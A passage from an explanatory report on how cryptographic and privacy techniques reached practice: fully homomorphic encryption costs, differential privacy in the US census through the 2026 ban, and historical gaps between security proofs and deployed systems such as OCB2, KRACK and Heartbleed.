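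This fix adds the assumption that picking out the right few numbers is computationally hard. Publishing the key encrypted under itself requires another assumption, that doing so is safe. Gentry knew of no attack that exploits the encrypted key but noted that the safety of publishing it is usually difficult to prove. Alice can avoid the second assumption by using a new key for each layer of the computation, but then she has to know the number of layers in advance.

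### What it cost, from 2011 to 2026

Gentry argued that the computation was heavy but "not totally unreasonable". At a security level of 2^λ, a refresh in his lattice scheme took on the order of λ^6 steps, about the same as one RSA decryption. But a web server does one RSA decryption per connection, while Gentry's method refreshed after every gate, or elementary operation on bits.

Nigel Smart and Frederik Vercauteren first tried to program the scheme in 2010, but they could not run the refresh. They estimated that it needed lattices of about 130 million dimensions, and they could not generate keys above 2,048. A year later, Gentry and Halevi's *Implementing Gentry’s Fully-Homomorphic Encryption Scheme* simplified the decryption step enough to run everything. One refresh on a single processor took 30 seconds with 2,048 dimensions and 30 minutes with 32,768. Their rough analysis suggested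 that only lattices of 8,192 dimensions or more might be secure, so the slower figures are the relevant ones. Encrypting one 16-byte block with the standard cipher AES takes about 5,000 AND gates, which would take more than 100 days at one 30-minute refresh per gate.

In *Fully Homomorphic Encryption without Bootstrapping*, Brakerski, Gentry and Vaikuntanathan showed how to avoid most of that work when the length of the computation is known in advance. Their schemes are based on learning with errors, the noisy-equations problem behind Kyber, and shrink the noise and the modulus together after each multiplication. Suppose the modulus is 10^100, the noise is 100, and each multiplication squares the noise. Without shrinking, the noise exceeds the modulus on the sixth multiplication. If the server divides both by 100 after every multiplication, the noise returns to 100 each time and the modulus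 is large enough for almost fifty multiplications.

AES then became the usual test. Gentry, Halevi and Smart ran it in 2012 without any refreshing (*Homomorphic Evaluation of the AES Circuit*), and they had rewritten the program by January 2015. Belaïd, Bon and colleagues used TFHE, a scheme for small values that refreshes quickly (*Further Improvements in AES Execution over TFHE*). Bae, Cheon and colleagues (*High-Throughput AES Transciphering using CKKS*, 2025) and Kim, Lee and colleagues (*Latency-Aware, High-Throughput Homomorphic AES Evaluation with CKKS*, 2026) used CKKS, which packs thousands of approximate numbers into one ciphertext. All the figures below are for AES, and those in the last column are averages over the batch.

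| Date | Blocks at once | Hardware | Total time | Time per block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 54 | Large-memory machine | 36 hours | 40 minutes |
| January 2015 | 120 | Small laptop | 4 minutes | 2 seconds |
| 2023 | 1 | One core of a laptop | 270 seconds | 270 seconds |
| 2025 | 1 | One core of the same laptop | 32 seconds | 32 seconds |
| October 2025 | 512 | One graphics processor | Under 3 seconds | Under 6 milliseconds |
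| June 2026 | 1 | RTX 5090 graphics processor | 26 milliseconds | 26 milliseconds |
| June 2026 | 2,048 | Graphics processor | About 0.14 seconds | 0.07 milliseconds |

The wait fell by a factor of about five million between the first row and the single block in June 2026. Better mathematics and much better hardware both contributed, and the early programs used security settings that Belaïd and colleagues call obsolete. The two laptop rows are a fairer comparison, because Belaïd and colleagues re-ran the older programs on one machine. In about two years, better algorithms alone made AES under TFHE eight times faster.

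The time per block also depends on batch size. Bae and colleagues got it below a millisecond, but only by processing 32,768 blocks together, which took over half a minute. That works for an overnight job but is too slow to be useful to someone waiting on a single answer.

The table does not show the slowdown, because it has no times for the same work without homomorphic encryption. Ordinary processors have built-in AES instructions, and one core can encrypt several gigabytes per second. The best rate that Kim and colleagues report for AES under homomorphic encryption is 238 kilobytes per second on a graphics processor, which is more than 10,000 times slower. *ZK in the Cryptographic Landscape* puts the general slowdown at roughly 1,000 to 10,000 times. AES is a harsh comparison because chip makers have done so much to speed up the ordinary version.

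A single refresh also became faster. In 2015 Ducas and Micciancio performed a simple operation on bits and refreshed the result in about half a second on a personal computer, while the leading library needed about six minutes per refresh. The six-minute refresh handled many values packed together, so the improvement per bit was much smaller. Zama's *Bootstrapping TFHE ciphertexts in less than one millisecond* reports refreshing a 4-bit value in under a millisecond on a graphics processor. Zama, which sells FHE software, made this measurement itself.

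### Where the remaining cost comes from

Data encrypted under FHE is much larger than the original. A TFHE ciphertext for one bit is a list of several hundred numbers, for example 630 numbers of 32 bits each, which makes the bit about 20,000 times larger. At that rate, a one-megabyte photograph would take about 20 gigabytes to upload. The standard remedy is transciphering, which is why so many researchers run AES under FHE. The user encrypts the photograph with a conventional cipher, which adds almost nothing to its size, and sends the cipher's key once, encrypted under FHE. The server then removes the conventional encryption while the data stays encrypted under FHE. This avoids the large upload, but the server has to do a long computation before it can start the one the user wanted. Several research groups have designed ciphers that take much less computation to remove than AES, but Belaïd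 and colleagues noted in 2025 that nobody had standardised one.

Refreshing takes by far the most computation of any operation in TFHE, and the amount rises steeply with the number of bits in each value, so designers usually keep values below about six bits and split longer numbers into pieces. TFHE partly offsets this by looking up the value in a table during the refresh, so the refresh also performs part of the program's computation. In the 2015 AES program, adding refreshes raised the time per block from two seconds to six.

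The server also has to move a lot of data. The public key in Gentry and Halevi's largest test was 2.3 gigabytes. Later schemes need less data, but their keys and ciphertexts still often don't fit in a processor's fast memory, and the arithmetic units sit idle until data arrives. Adding more arithmetic units doesn't shorten that delay, so designers of FHE hardware have to devote much of the chip to memory.

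The last cause adds steps instead of making each step slower. An ordinary program finds a name in a sorted list of a million by looking at about 20 entries. A server searching an encrypted list has to process all million, because skipping entries would reveal that they were irrelevant. When a program chooses between two branches, the server computes both and combines them so that the unwanted result cancels out. It must run every loop as many times as any input could need. The length of the answer must also be fixed, so a search returns, say, exactly one megabyte, padded or cut to fit. AES performs the same steps on every input, so the times in the table include none of this extra work. A program full of searches and early exits would slow down much more than the AES figures suggest.

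### Private lookups

The cryptographer Yevgeniy Dodis wrote in *The Cost of Cryptography* (Nautilus, 2013) that FHE could let Google answer a search without seeing the query, but that the algorithms were too slow to be feasible. Much narrower lookups have since reached ordinary users. In 2021 Microsoft's Edge browser began using homomorphic encryption to check saved passwords against lists of stolen ones. In September 2024 Apple's iOS 18 introduced a caller-identification service in which a server looks up an incoming phone number without learning it.

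A lookup of this kind needs very little computation per record. Suppose a server holds four one-bit records, 1, 0, 1 and 1, and Alice wants the third. She sends encryptions of 0, 0, 1 and 0, whose remainders under her key of 1001 are 4, 6, 11 and 8. The server adds the ciphertexts whose matching record is 1. The sum has a remainder of 4 + 11 + 8 = 23, which is odd, so Alice reads 1. If the third record were 0, the remainder would be 12, which is even, and she would read 0. The server can't tell which record she wanted.

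The server owns the records and keeps them unencrypted, so in this example it never multiplies two ciphertexts, and the noise grows only by addition. Even a million records would add only about 20 bits of noise. Real services use more elaborate versions that compress the query, but the computation is still short, has a known length and processes every record the same way. The designers can therefore choose settings that need no refresh and pack thousands of values into each ciphertext. The answer is also small, and a phone's owner won't notice a delay of a fraction of a second.

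These services still have to process every record, and Apple's photo search shows one way to reduce that work. To recognise a landmark in a picture, the phone sends an encrypted description of it and tells the server which part of the landmark list to search. Gentry described this trade of privacy for less computation in 2010: a user who reveals that the files she wants lie in a certain 1% of her data cuts the server's work by a factor of 100. Apple tries to limit what the server can infer by adding fake requests and using a relay that hides who is asking. Apple turned the feature on by default, and some users objected that it had not asked them first.

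It is debatable whether these products count as deployments of Gentry's 2009 result. They use schemes that grew out of his work, but they omit bootstrapping, which made encryption fully homomorphic. Eyal Kushilevitz and Rafail Ostrovsky had already shown in 1997 how to do private lookups on a single server with encryption that supports only addition.

### Is there a floor?

According to *ZK in the Cryptographic Landscape*, the slowdown fell from about a million to about a thousand in 15 years, and companies developing specialised chips promise to cut it by another factor of 100 to 1,000. DARPA, the American defence research agency, has funded such chips since 2021. If the chips perform as promised, the slowdown would fall to a factor of between one and ten.

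That calculation is too generous. It starts from the low end of the range, and at the high end the remaining slowdown would be a factor of 10 to 100. Chip makers usually compare a new chip with FHE software running on an ordinary processor, and graphics processors already provide some of that speedup. The unencrypted computation could also move to faster hardware, as AES did.

Pessimists suspect that no engineering can remove the overhead caused by noise and large ciphertexts. Gentry observed in *Computing on the edge of chaos* (2014) that all the schemes then known used essentially the same noisy approach, and the later schemes TFHE and CKKS use it too. But nobody has proved that noise is necessary, and theory gives the optimists some support. In 2012 Gentry, Halevi and Smart proved that for computations with enough parallel work, the overhead per gate need grow only as a power of the logarithm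 of the security parameter. This leaves open the possibility of a modest overhead at practical sizes but does not guarantee it, because such results ignore constant factors, and a constant of 1,000 would satisfy the theorem.

In 2023 Wei-Kai Lin, Ethan Mook and Daniel Wichs showed that a server can answer encrypted lookups in a list it can read without touching every record, if it prepares the list beforehand. The server converts the list once into a larger structure, then answers each query by reading only a tiny part of it. The positions it reads depend only on the encrypted query, so they reveal nothing about what is being looked up. Gentry's 2010 argument that privacy requires the server to touch every record therefore holds only when the server has not prepared the data. The structure is still too large for practical use.

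## How did differential privacy get from a definition to the United States census?

Homomorphic encryption hides data from the computer that processes it, but the decrypted answer can still reveal the data. Any table a statistical agency publishes carries the same risk. Differential privacy, which four researchers defined in 2006, limits how much published results can reveal about any one person. The US Census Bureau used a version of it for a map of commuting in 2008 and for the 2020 census, but in June 2026 the department that oversees the Bureau banned it.

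### The 2003 reconstruction attack

Dinur and Nissim (2003), in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, studied a database with one secret bit per person, such as whether the person has a certain illness. An analyst can ask how many people in any group are ill, and the database gives a slightly wrong number. Dinur and Nissim proved that small errors do not protect the secrets from an analyst who asks enough questions.

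Suppose the database covers 100 people and every answer is within 5 of the truth. The attacker asks how many people are ill in every possible group, then writes down any list that marks each person as ill or healthy and fits all the answers to within 5. If the list marked 11 ill people as healthy, the true count for that group would be 11 and the count from the list would be 0, and no answer is within 5 of both. So the list misses at most 10 ill people, and by the same argument it wrongly marks at most 10 healthy people as ill, which means it is right about at least 80 of the 100.

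Nobody could ask about all 2^100 groups, but a second attack uses randomly chosen questions and needs only a modest multiple of as many as there are people. It works when the errors are well below the square root of the number of people. With 10,000 people the square root is 100, so if the errors were about 10, the number of people the attacker got wrong would be on the order of 100. The attacker doesn't need to name anyone either, because he can pick out groups using facts he already knows, such as eye colour and month of birth (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, 2020).

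### The 2006 definition

Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, the journal version of their 2006 conference paper, turned this problem into a definition. A procedure M takes a database and produces a partly random output. M is ε-differentially private if

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S]

for every set S of possible outputs and every pair of databases x and x′ that differ by one person's record. When ε (epsilon) is small, e^ε is close to 1, so whatever the agency publishes, it was almost as likely to publish the same thing without you.

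Differential privacy requires no computational hardness assumption. Its guarantee holds even against an attacker with unlimited computing power who already knows everyone else's record. It does not, however, stop people from learning general facts. If a study finds that smoking causes lung disease, an insurer who knows that Alice smokes will conclude that she is at higher risk of it. The insurer would have reached the same conclusion if Alice had stayed out of the study, so the study has not violated her differential privacy.

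An old survey method for embarrassing questions meets the definition. Each person tosses a coin and answers truthfully on tails. On heads, he tosses again and says yes or no according to the second coin. He therefore says yes three times in four if that is his true answer, and one time in four if it isn't. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. If 40% of people say yes, the analyst can work out that the true share is 30%, because 0.3 × 3/4 + 0.7 × 1/4 = 0.4. An observer who hears one person say yes should raise his estimate of the chance that this is the person's true answer from 30% to only 56%.

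A trusted agency that holds the real data needs much less noise. Suppose 120 people in a town have the illness. One person can change that count by at most 1, so the count's sensitivity is 1. The agency adds random noise from the Laplace distribution, in which the probability of an error y is proportional to e^(−|y|/b). The scale b is the sensitivity divided by ε, so at ε = 0.5 it is 2. If the agency publishes 123, the noise was 3, with a relative probability of e^(−1.5). If Alice, one of the 120, were missing from the data, the count would be 119 and the noise 4, with a relative probability of e^(−2). The ratio of the two probabilities is e^0.5, or about 1.65, and it can't be larger for any other published number. About 95% of the time the published figure is within 6 of the truth, an error that matters much more for a village than for a city.

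### How losses add up

If an agency publishes two results about the same people, each at ε = 0.5, the ratios multiply and the total ε is at most 1. Repeated releases do weaken privacy. Someone who got the same count 100 times, each with fresh noise at ε = 0.5, could average the answers and reduce the typical error to about 0.3, which is small enough to recover the exact count. The total ε would then be 50.

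If an agency wants to keep its total ε at 0.5 while publishing 100 counts, each of which could include the same person, it has to publish each count at an ε of 0.005, which raises the noise scale from 2 to 200. The ε values for separate city blocks don't add up this way, since a person lives on only one block, but every resident is also counted in a county and a state. If the agency accepts a tiny probability, called δ, that the limit fails, better accounting lets the total grow roughly with the square root of the number of results. Even so, an agency that publishes billions of statistics from one set of records must accept a lot of noise or a large ε.

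### Maps, phones and language models

The Census Bureau's OnTheMap, which shows where workers live and work, was the first large public system to use a variation of differential privacy. It was a new product, so nobody had older, exact figures to compare it with.

Google and Apple instead added the noise on each user's own device before the data left it. Google's RAPPOR, from 2014, used an elaborate form of randomized response to learn about settings in the Chrome browser, and Apple began using the local approach in 2016 to learn things such as which emoji people type. The companies never hold the true answers, but they need very large numbers of users. On a block of 100 people, the coin-toss survey typically misses the true count by about 9, which makes it too inaccurate for a census. *Challenges and Opportunities for Differential Privacy in the U.S. Federal Government* (2024) points out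 that technology companies kept to narrow tasks with experts in charge.

More recently, developers have used differential privacy to train language models, which can memorise and repeat passages from their training text. The software calculates how each example would change the model, shrinks any change above a fixed size, sums the changes and adds noise. The shrinking limits the influence of any one example, much as one person can change a count by at most 1. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a billion-parameter model trained this way from scratch. Google detected no memorisation in its tests, but the model performed only about as well as non-private models from five years earlier.

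| System | Epsilon | What the figure covers | e^ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| OnTheMap, 2008 | 8.6 | A worker's record | About 5,400 |
| RAPPOR, 2014 | 0.5 | One report of a Chrome user's home page | 1.7 |
| RAPPOR, 2014 | 2 | All reports of the same home page | 8 |
| Apple's emoji counts | 4 | One report, with one allowed per day | 55 |
| 2020 census, redistricting data | 17.14 | A person's record | About 28 million |
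| 2020 census, redistricting data | 2.47 | A housing unit's record | 12 |
| VaultGemma, 2025 | 2 | One stretch of 1,024 tokens (word fragments) | 7 |

The limits in the table are hard to compare because they protect different things. VaultGemma's limit of 2 covers one stretch of text, so a fact that appears in ten stretches has a limit of 20. The privacy loss from Apple's daily reports also adds up. In 2017 outside researchers reverse-engineered Apple's Mac software and found that it allowed up to 16 per day in total across four features. Apple objected that adding the features together assumed it could link them to the same person.

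### What the Census Bureau ran into

The Census Bureau had protected earlier censuses mainly by swapping. According to the privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines, the Bureau picked households at random in small areas, where people are easiest to identify, and exchanged their records with those of other households. It kept the details secret. Then the Bureau attacked its own 2010 tables. It reconstructed a record for each of the 308.7 million people counted, and 46% matched a real record exactly on block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. By linking the records to commercial databases, it put the right name on about 52 million. It had announced in 2017 that it would use differential privacy for the 2020 census.

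Garfinkel, Abowd and Powazek (2018), in *Issues Encountered Deploying Differential Privacy*, described the difficulties while the work was under way. Garfinkel and Abowd were at the Bureau, and Abowd, its chief scientist, led the change. OnTheMap had prepared them surprisingly little, because converting a census that dates from 1790 is much harder than designing something new. Their list includes several obstacles that no theorem could remove:

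- **Staff.** Few universities taught the subject, usually in a single advanced computer science course, while the Bureau mostly hired graduates in mathematics, statistics and economics.
- **Computing.** Testing the new method on old census data needed at least a thousand times the computing power of the 2010 census. Security concerns delayed the move to cloud computers that could supply it.
- **Record-level data.** Researchers expected files of individual records, which are very hard to protect while keeping them useful for any purpose.
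- **Epsilon.** The theory treats ε as a policy choice but gives policymakers little help in making it. For the Bureau's first product, a committee looked at graphs of accuracy against privacy loss, picked a value and then tripled it to leave room for later releases.
- **Tools.** There was hardly any software for doing the calculations or for checking that a program did them correctly.

They compared the tools available for differential privacy, 12 years after its founding paper, to those available for public-key cryptography in 1989, about six years before web browsers used it.

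The mathematics also had gaps. A count of the children in households headed by a woman has high sensitivity, because one household can change the count by as many children as the rules allow. If the maximum were ten, the noise would be ten times larger than for an ordinary count. Some figures had to stay exact, and nobody had a well-developed theory of what the guarantee meant in that case. Programmers wanted to rerun the noise if the first results looked bad, but choosing among outputs in this way breaks the guarantee.

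The Bureau's eventual method added noise to counts at each level from the nation down to the block, then adjusted the counts so that the tables added up and none was negative. Early test data used an ε of 4 for personal records. After data users complained about accuracy, the Bureau gradually raised ε, settling on 17.14 in June 2021. It published the redistricting data that August.

### Does an epsilon of 17 mean anything?

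According to Garfinkel and colleagues, the creators of differential privacy initially expected values of ε "much less than one". OpenDP's *Randomized Response Surveys* reports that theorists often recommend about 1. Since e^17 is about 24 million, people in a coin-toss survey at ε = 17 would lie only about once in 24 million answers. A critic can fairly object that this guarantees nothing. Frank McSherry, one of the definition's inventors, made a similar criticism of Apple's software in 2017, calling a value of 14 per day relatively pointless.

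Defenders reply that ε is a limit for the worst case, in which an attacker uses every table at once and already knows everybody else's answers. The Bureau spread the 17.14 over many tables and several levels of geography, so much less than the total applies to someone trying to learn one fact about a neighbour. A large ε also doesn't show that an attack exists. The older methods had no such limit at all, because swapping left the total population of each block exact.

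These are good reasons to think the 2020 data were safer than the 2010 data, but they rely on guesses about what real attackers are likely to know and do. The definition was appealing because it made such guesses unnecessary. At ε = 17, most of the evidence for protection comes from tests, so the dispute over the Bureau's test attack mattered.

Steven Ruggles of the University of Minnesota, who runs a large archive of population data, was the best-known critic. He and David Van Riper argued in 2022 that many of the Bureau's matches were luck, since a crowded block contains somebody of almost every age and sex. They found that guessing ages and sexes at random did nearly as well. Abowd and colleagues answered in 2023 with a stricter test. In 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people, an attacker could confirm from the published tables alone that every reconstructed record was right, with ages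 grouped into 38 ranges. In those blocks, the attack inferred the race and ethnicity of 3.4 million people who differed from their neighbours, with 95% accuracy. Abowd's team also reported that the 2020 method withstood the attack. The stricter test answers the objection about luck fairly well, though most of the evidence comes from the agency defending its own decision.

Ruggles also objected on legal grounds. He argued that the law forbids the Bureau to identify people, and that differential privacy goes further by hiding the characteristics of people whose identity is already known. The Bureau interprets its duty more broadly, as preventing anyone from matching respondents to their answers.

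NIST, which ran the post-quantum competition, tried to give buyers a way to judge such claims. In its *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, drafted in 2023 and finished in March 2025, it advises them to consider ε together with the unit it protects, such as a person or a single report, and to check how the organisation collects and secures the raw data. The guidelines give buyers a common vocabulary but do not set an acceptable ε. Choosing that number, which troubled the Bureau in 2018, remains a policy decision.

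### Data users and the Alabama lawsuit

Some early tests produced alarming errors. In one set of test data, the population of Kalawao County in Hawaii went from 90 to 716. Much of the distortion came from adjustments made after the noise was added. If a block has no Black residents, the noise is as likely to be negative as positive, but the Bureau cannot publish a negative count, so it raises −3 to 0. With Laplace noise of scale 2, this adds an average of one fictitious person per such block. Because the totals for larger areas are nearly fixed, other counts must be reduced to compensate, usually those of larger groups.

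In 2021 Christopher Kenny, Shiro Kuriwaki and colleagues at Harvard found that the Bureau's test data from that April undercounted areas that were mixed by race or party. The Bureau then raised ε. In 2024 the same group found that the 2020 method was about as accurate as swapping, and that its errors were generally no larger than other errors in the census, though they could be substantial in places with few people.

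Alabama sued in March 2021, arguing that the noise would give it false counts for drawing its voting districts, and sixteen other states supported the suit. In June, three federal judges refused to block the method, and Alabama dropped the case that September. States across the country then drew their districts with the noisy data, as MTPR's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) reports.

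### The ban of June 2026

The political attack came four years later, in October 2025, when Senator Jim Banks of Indiana claimed that the privacy method had given Democrats extra seats in Congress. But the Census Bureau had added no noise to the state totals that decide how many seats each state gets. Even Ruggles rejected the claim. Talking Points Memo's *How a Baseless, Right-Wing Social Media Panic Led to Dramatic Changes* reports him saying that neither differential privacy nor swapping could affect those totals. A group co-founded by Stephen Miller, President Trump's deputy chief of staff, sued over the method in 2025, but a court ruled that it had sued too late.

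On 4 June 2026 the Department of Commerce ordered that "noise infusion shall not be used for any statistical product" of the Bureau. The department's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) makes coarsening the preferred method, which means publishing less detail, for example by rounding or grouping ages. The Bureau may withhold figures only as a last resort. A spokesperson told NPR that indiscriminate use of noise had undermined confidence in the data, but did not reply when asked for examples.

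The ban covers much more than differential privacy. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) counts swapping and synthetic data as noise too, so the Bureau can't return to its 2010 methods. This is why the order disrupted the American Community Survey, the detailed yearly survey that guides much federal spending, even though the Bureau had never managed to apply differential privacy to it. The Bureau hadn't done so because in 2018 there was no accepted way to apply it to the survey's kind of sample. The survey's first results for 2025 came out at the end of October, six weeks late. By late November the Bureau had set no date for the next batch, according to Talking Points Memo's *A Critical Census Bureau Survey Is in Limbo*.

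A coarsened figure is true as far as it goes, and users find it easier to understand than a random error. But exact figures can still be combined to reveal facts about individuals. If one table shows 11 disabled people aged 60 or over on a street and another shows 10 aged 61 or over, anyone who knows the only 60-year-old there has learned that he is disabled. Wider age groups and larger areas make this harder, but there is no proved limit on what can still be learned. Johnson and Bowen argue in *Commerce’s Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis* that the order moves the Bureau closer to the standards of the 1980 census, which the Bureau has called insufficient. In *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products”* (2026), the Association of Public Data Users expects the order to bring less privacy, less usable data or both. Abowd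 told NPR that most political mapmakers would probably find coarsened redistricting data unusable.

The Bureau calls the order a positive shift. It plans to release test data for the 2030 census in mid-2027 and to finish converting the American Community Survey by 2029. The published 2020 figures will not change. In 2018 the Bureau intended to extend differential privacy or something similar to all its publications.

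Congress could overrule the department, but the president would probably veto the bill. Terri Ann Lowenthal, a former congressional census staffer, says in Talking Points Memo's *How a Democratic Congress Could Stop the Right-Wing Census Takeover* that the president would find it harder to veto a condition attached to the department's funding. A new president could also revoke the order in 2029, but that would leave little more than a year before the count, and Abowd says the redistricting data already need a complete redesign to comply with the ban.

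## How much of the proof survives in the deployed system?

The 2020 census tables satisfied the definition of differential privacy, but at an epsilon of 17 the definition guaranteed little. Cryptographic systems can lose their guarantees in other ways. The proof may contain a mistake, be too weak at the key sizes people use, or rely on a model that leaves out something a real attacker can do. The software may also differ from the scheme the proof covers.

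### A mistake in the proof: OCB2

AES encrypts 16 bytes at a time, so longer messages require a procedure called a mode of operation. In 2004, Phillip Rogaway published OCB2, a very fast mode that also attaches a short check value, called a tag, so that the receiver can reject altered messages. According to Rogaway's proof, nobody could forge a message, except with a tiny probability, without also finding a weakness in AES. An international standard included OCB2 in 2009. In *Cryptanalysis of OCB2*, Inoue and Minematsu (2018) write that people widely believed it to be secure "thanks to the provable security proofs".

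OCB2 combines each block with a secret mask before applying AES. For most blocks it applies the mask again afterwards, but for the last block it skips this second masking to save an operation. The 2004 paper warned that the two treatments must never meet the same input and mask, because the difference between the outputs would be the mask itself. But OCB2 doesn't always obey that rule when it decrypts a forged message. The attack works like this, with the ⊕ of polar codes applied to whole strings bit by bit:

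1. The attacker gets the sender to encrypt a two-block message whose first block is the number 128 in binary. The first encrypted block is mask ⊕ AES(mask ⊕ 128).
2. She flips one bit of that encrypted block and sends it alone, as if it were a complete message.
3. The receiver now treats it as a last block. For last blocks, OCB2 feeds the length in bits into AES, so the receiver computes AES(mask ⊕ 128), the same input as before but without the outer mask.
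4. The leftover mask shifts the tag calculation, and the correct tag for the fake message turns out to be the string that hid the second block of the real one. The attacker knows that string, because it is the second block ⊕ its encryption.

The receiver accepts the forgery every time, however strong AES is. The forgery decrypts to the secret mask with one bit flipped. This looks like gibberish, but an attacker who sees it can then forge messages of her choice.

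Inoue and Minematsu had been rereading the proof for educational purposes. They found a small gap and, because they trusted the design, tried several times to repair it. Less than three weeks after they published the forgeries, other cryptographers had extended the attack to decrypt whole messages, and OCB2 was removed from the standard in 2019. Nobody had published the error in the previous 14 years, and a 2013 paper had claimed a second proof under weaker assumptions about AES. Bernstein (2018) called the episode "terrifying", although he thought that Rogaway's later version, OCB3, seemed safe. One extra XOR per message would have prevented the attack.

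Patents had kept OCB2 out of most open-source software, which limited the damage, but nobody knows how many commercial products used it.

### A gap in the model: Wi-Fi

When a phone joins a protected Wi-Fi network, it exchanges four messages with the router to agree on a fresh key. In 2005 Changhua He and colleagues proved that this handshake, part of the WPA2 protocol, produces a secret key even if an attacker alters and replays messages. Other researchers had proved that the encryption that follows is secure as long as the sender never uses the same packet number twice with one key. Both results still stand, but *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef and Piessens, 2017) showed that an attacker within radio range could decrypt traffic.

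The phone installs the key when the third message arrives and starts numbering its packets from zero. If the router gets no reply, it resends that message. The phone then reinstalls the same key and restarts the numbering from zero, so an attacker who blocks the reply can make packet numbers repeat.

WPA2 encrypts a packet by XORing it with a string of bits computed from the key and the packet number. Suppose that string is 0110. A packet containing 1010 becomes 1100, and a later packet with the same number, containing 0011, becomes 0101. An attacker can often guess the first packet, then compute 1100 ⊕ 1010 = 0110 and use it to turn 0101 back into 0011.

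On Linux and Android 6 the result was worse. The software wiped the key from memory after first installing it, as a remark in the standard suggested, so the second time it installed an all-zero key.

In the blog post *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), the cryptographer Matthew Green attributes the failure to people analysing the handshake and the encryption separately. Apparently nobody had analysed the two together. Green also blames the IEEE, which writes the Wi-Fi standards, for working in private meetings and never formally describing how a device should react to each message.

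Manufacturers fixed the flaw with updates that stop a device from reinstalling a key, but in 2018 Vanhoef reported a way around the official defence. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, by Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, reports that the protocol's specification runs to more than 3,000 pages and that nobody had previously given a formal argument that the patches were enough. Their 2020 model was the first detailed enough to detect the 2017 attack, and the patched protocol passed their analysis.

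Models also usually leave out time. The standard definitions let an attacker see messages and results, but a real attacker can also measure how long a computer takes. The toy RSA key from 1977 had the secret exponent 343, which is 101010111 in binary. A computer usually raises a number to that power by squaring once for each digit after the first, and also multiplying when the digit is 1. Someone who can time each step can read off the exponent. In 1996 Paul Kocher showed that the total times for many messages are enough to recover it, and in 2003 David Brumley and Dan Boneh recovered a web server's RSA key across a local network. Neither attack contradicts any theorem about RSA. Programmers now try to write code that performs the same steps whatever the secret is.

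### A loose reduction

A reduction turns an attack on a scheme into a solution to a hard problem, but the solution may take much longer than the attack. Suppose the problem needs 2^128 steps, and the reduction turns an attack of T steps into a solution of 2^40 × T steps. Then

2^40 × T ≥ 2^128, so T ≥ 2^88.

The 128-bit assumption gives only an 88-bit guarantee. In 2025 the computers that secure Bitcoin performed roughly 10^21 hash calculations per second. If each step of the attack took only as much work as one hash calculation, those computers would finish 2^88 steps in under four days and 2^128 steps in about ten billion years.

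A loss like this often comes from guessing. Suppose 2^40 devices, about a trillion, each have their own 128-bit key for computing tags. To prove that all the devices are safe, the reduction takes one key that is supposed to be hard to find and places it at random among the others. When the attacker breaks a device, the chance that it is the one with that key is only 1 in 2^40.

In this example the loss corresponds to a real attack. If every device tags the same message, an attacker can list all the tags, try keys one by one and compare each result with the whole list. She expects a match after about 2^88 tries. Sanjit Chatterjee, Alfred Menezes and Palash Sarkar pointed out this kind of attack in 2011. In other cases nobody has found an attack that exploits the gap, and the loss may only reflect the limits of the proof technique.

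Designers mostly choose key sizes as if the reduction lost nothing. To keep 128-bit security after a loss of 2^40, they would have to start from a 168-bit assumption. For elliptic curves, that would mean 336-bit numbers instead of 256-bit ones, and about 2.3 times the computation. The worst-case theorem behind lattice schemes loses far more than 2^128 at practical sizes, so Kyber's designers relied on estimates of the best known attacks instead.

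A proof with explicit numbers can still be very useful. For OCB3, the attacker's advantage after the sender has encrypted σ blocks with one key is at most about

6σ² / 2^128,

plus small terms for guessing tags and for any weakness in AES. The internet specification limits each key to 2^48 blocks, or about four petabytes, which makes this about one in 700 million. Near 2^64 blocks the formula gives a number above 1 and therefore guarantees nothing. A known attack works at about that volume, so the warning is accurate.

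### A fault in the code: Heartbleed

TLS has an optional "heartbeat", in which one computer sends a short text and its length, and the other sends the text back to show that the connection is alive. OpenSSL, the most widely used TLS library, did not check the stated length against the text it received. If an attacker sent one byte and claimed to have sent 64,000, the server replied with that byte and almost 64,000 more from the neighbouring memory. These could include passwords or the server's private key.

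The bug had been in released versions for two years when it became public. Site owners had to update the software, and they also needed new keys and certificates, because the attack normally left no trace in a server's logs. RSA, Diffie-Hellman and AES worked as designed. The mistake was in ordinary message-handling code, which no security proof had covered.

### Machine-checked code

A programmer can write a specification for a piece of code and prove that the code matches it for every input, using a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. For multiplication modulo a 256-bit prime, testing can't do this, because there are about 2^512 pairs of inputs and a mistake in carrying a digit may affect only a few of them. The proofs usually also show that the code never reads memory it shouldn't and that its sequence of steps doesn't depend on secrets.

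By 2025 such code was running in software that billions of people use, mostly without knowing it:

| Software | What people have verified | Where the code comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Arithmetic for elliptic curves | Fiat-Crypto, from MIT |
| Firefox | Elliptic-curve key exchange, ML-KEM | HACL* and libcrux |
| OpenSSH (remote login) | ML-KEM | libcrux |
| Python 3.14 | The standard hash functions | HACL* |
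| Amazon's AWS-LC library | Machine code for large-number arithmetic | s2n-bignum |

Verification has also exposed errors in other people's code. Engineers at Cryspen, the company behind libcrux, were verifying their implementation of Kyber when they noticed that the designers' reference code divided a secret number by 3,329. On some processors, division takes longer for some numbers than for others, and researchers used these timing differences to recover keys.

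A proof covers only the layer of the system it was written for. In 2024 Antoon Purnal found that a common compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, had turned part of the ML-KEM sample code that was written to run in constant time into a branch that depended on a secret, which let him recover a private key on a laptop in under ten minutes. Amazon avoids this problem for its arithmetic by verifying the machine code itself. Verified arithmetic would not have stopped Heartbleed, because the faulty code did no cryptography, but a programming language that checks the bounds of every memory access would have.

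Researchers have also begun to check security proofs by machine. In 2024 a group did this for ML-KEM, whose proof is long enough that a human referee could easily miss a gap like the one in OCB2.

### Koblitz and Menezes against provable security

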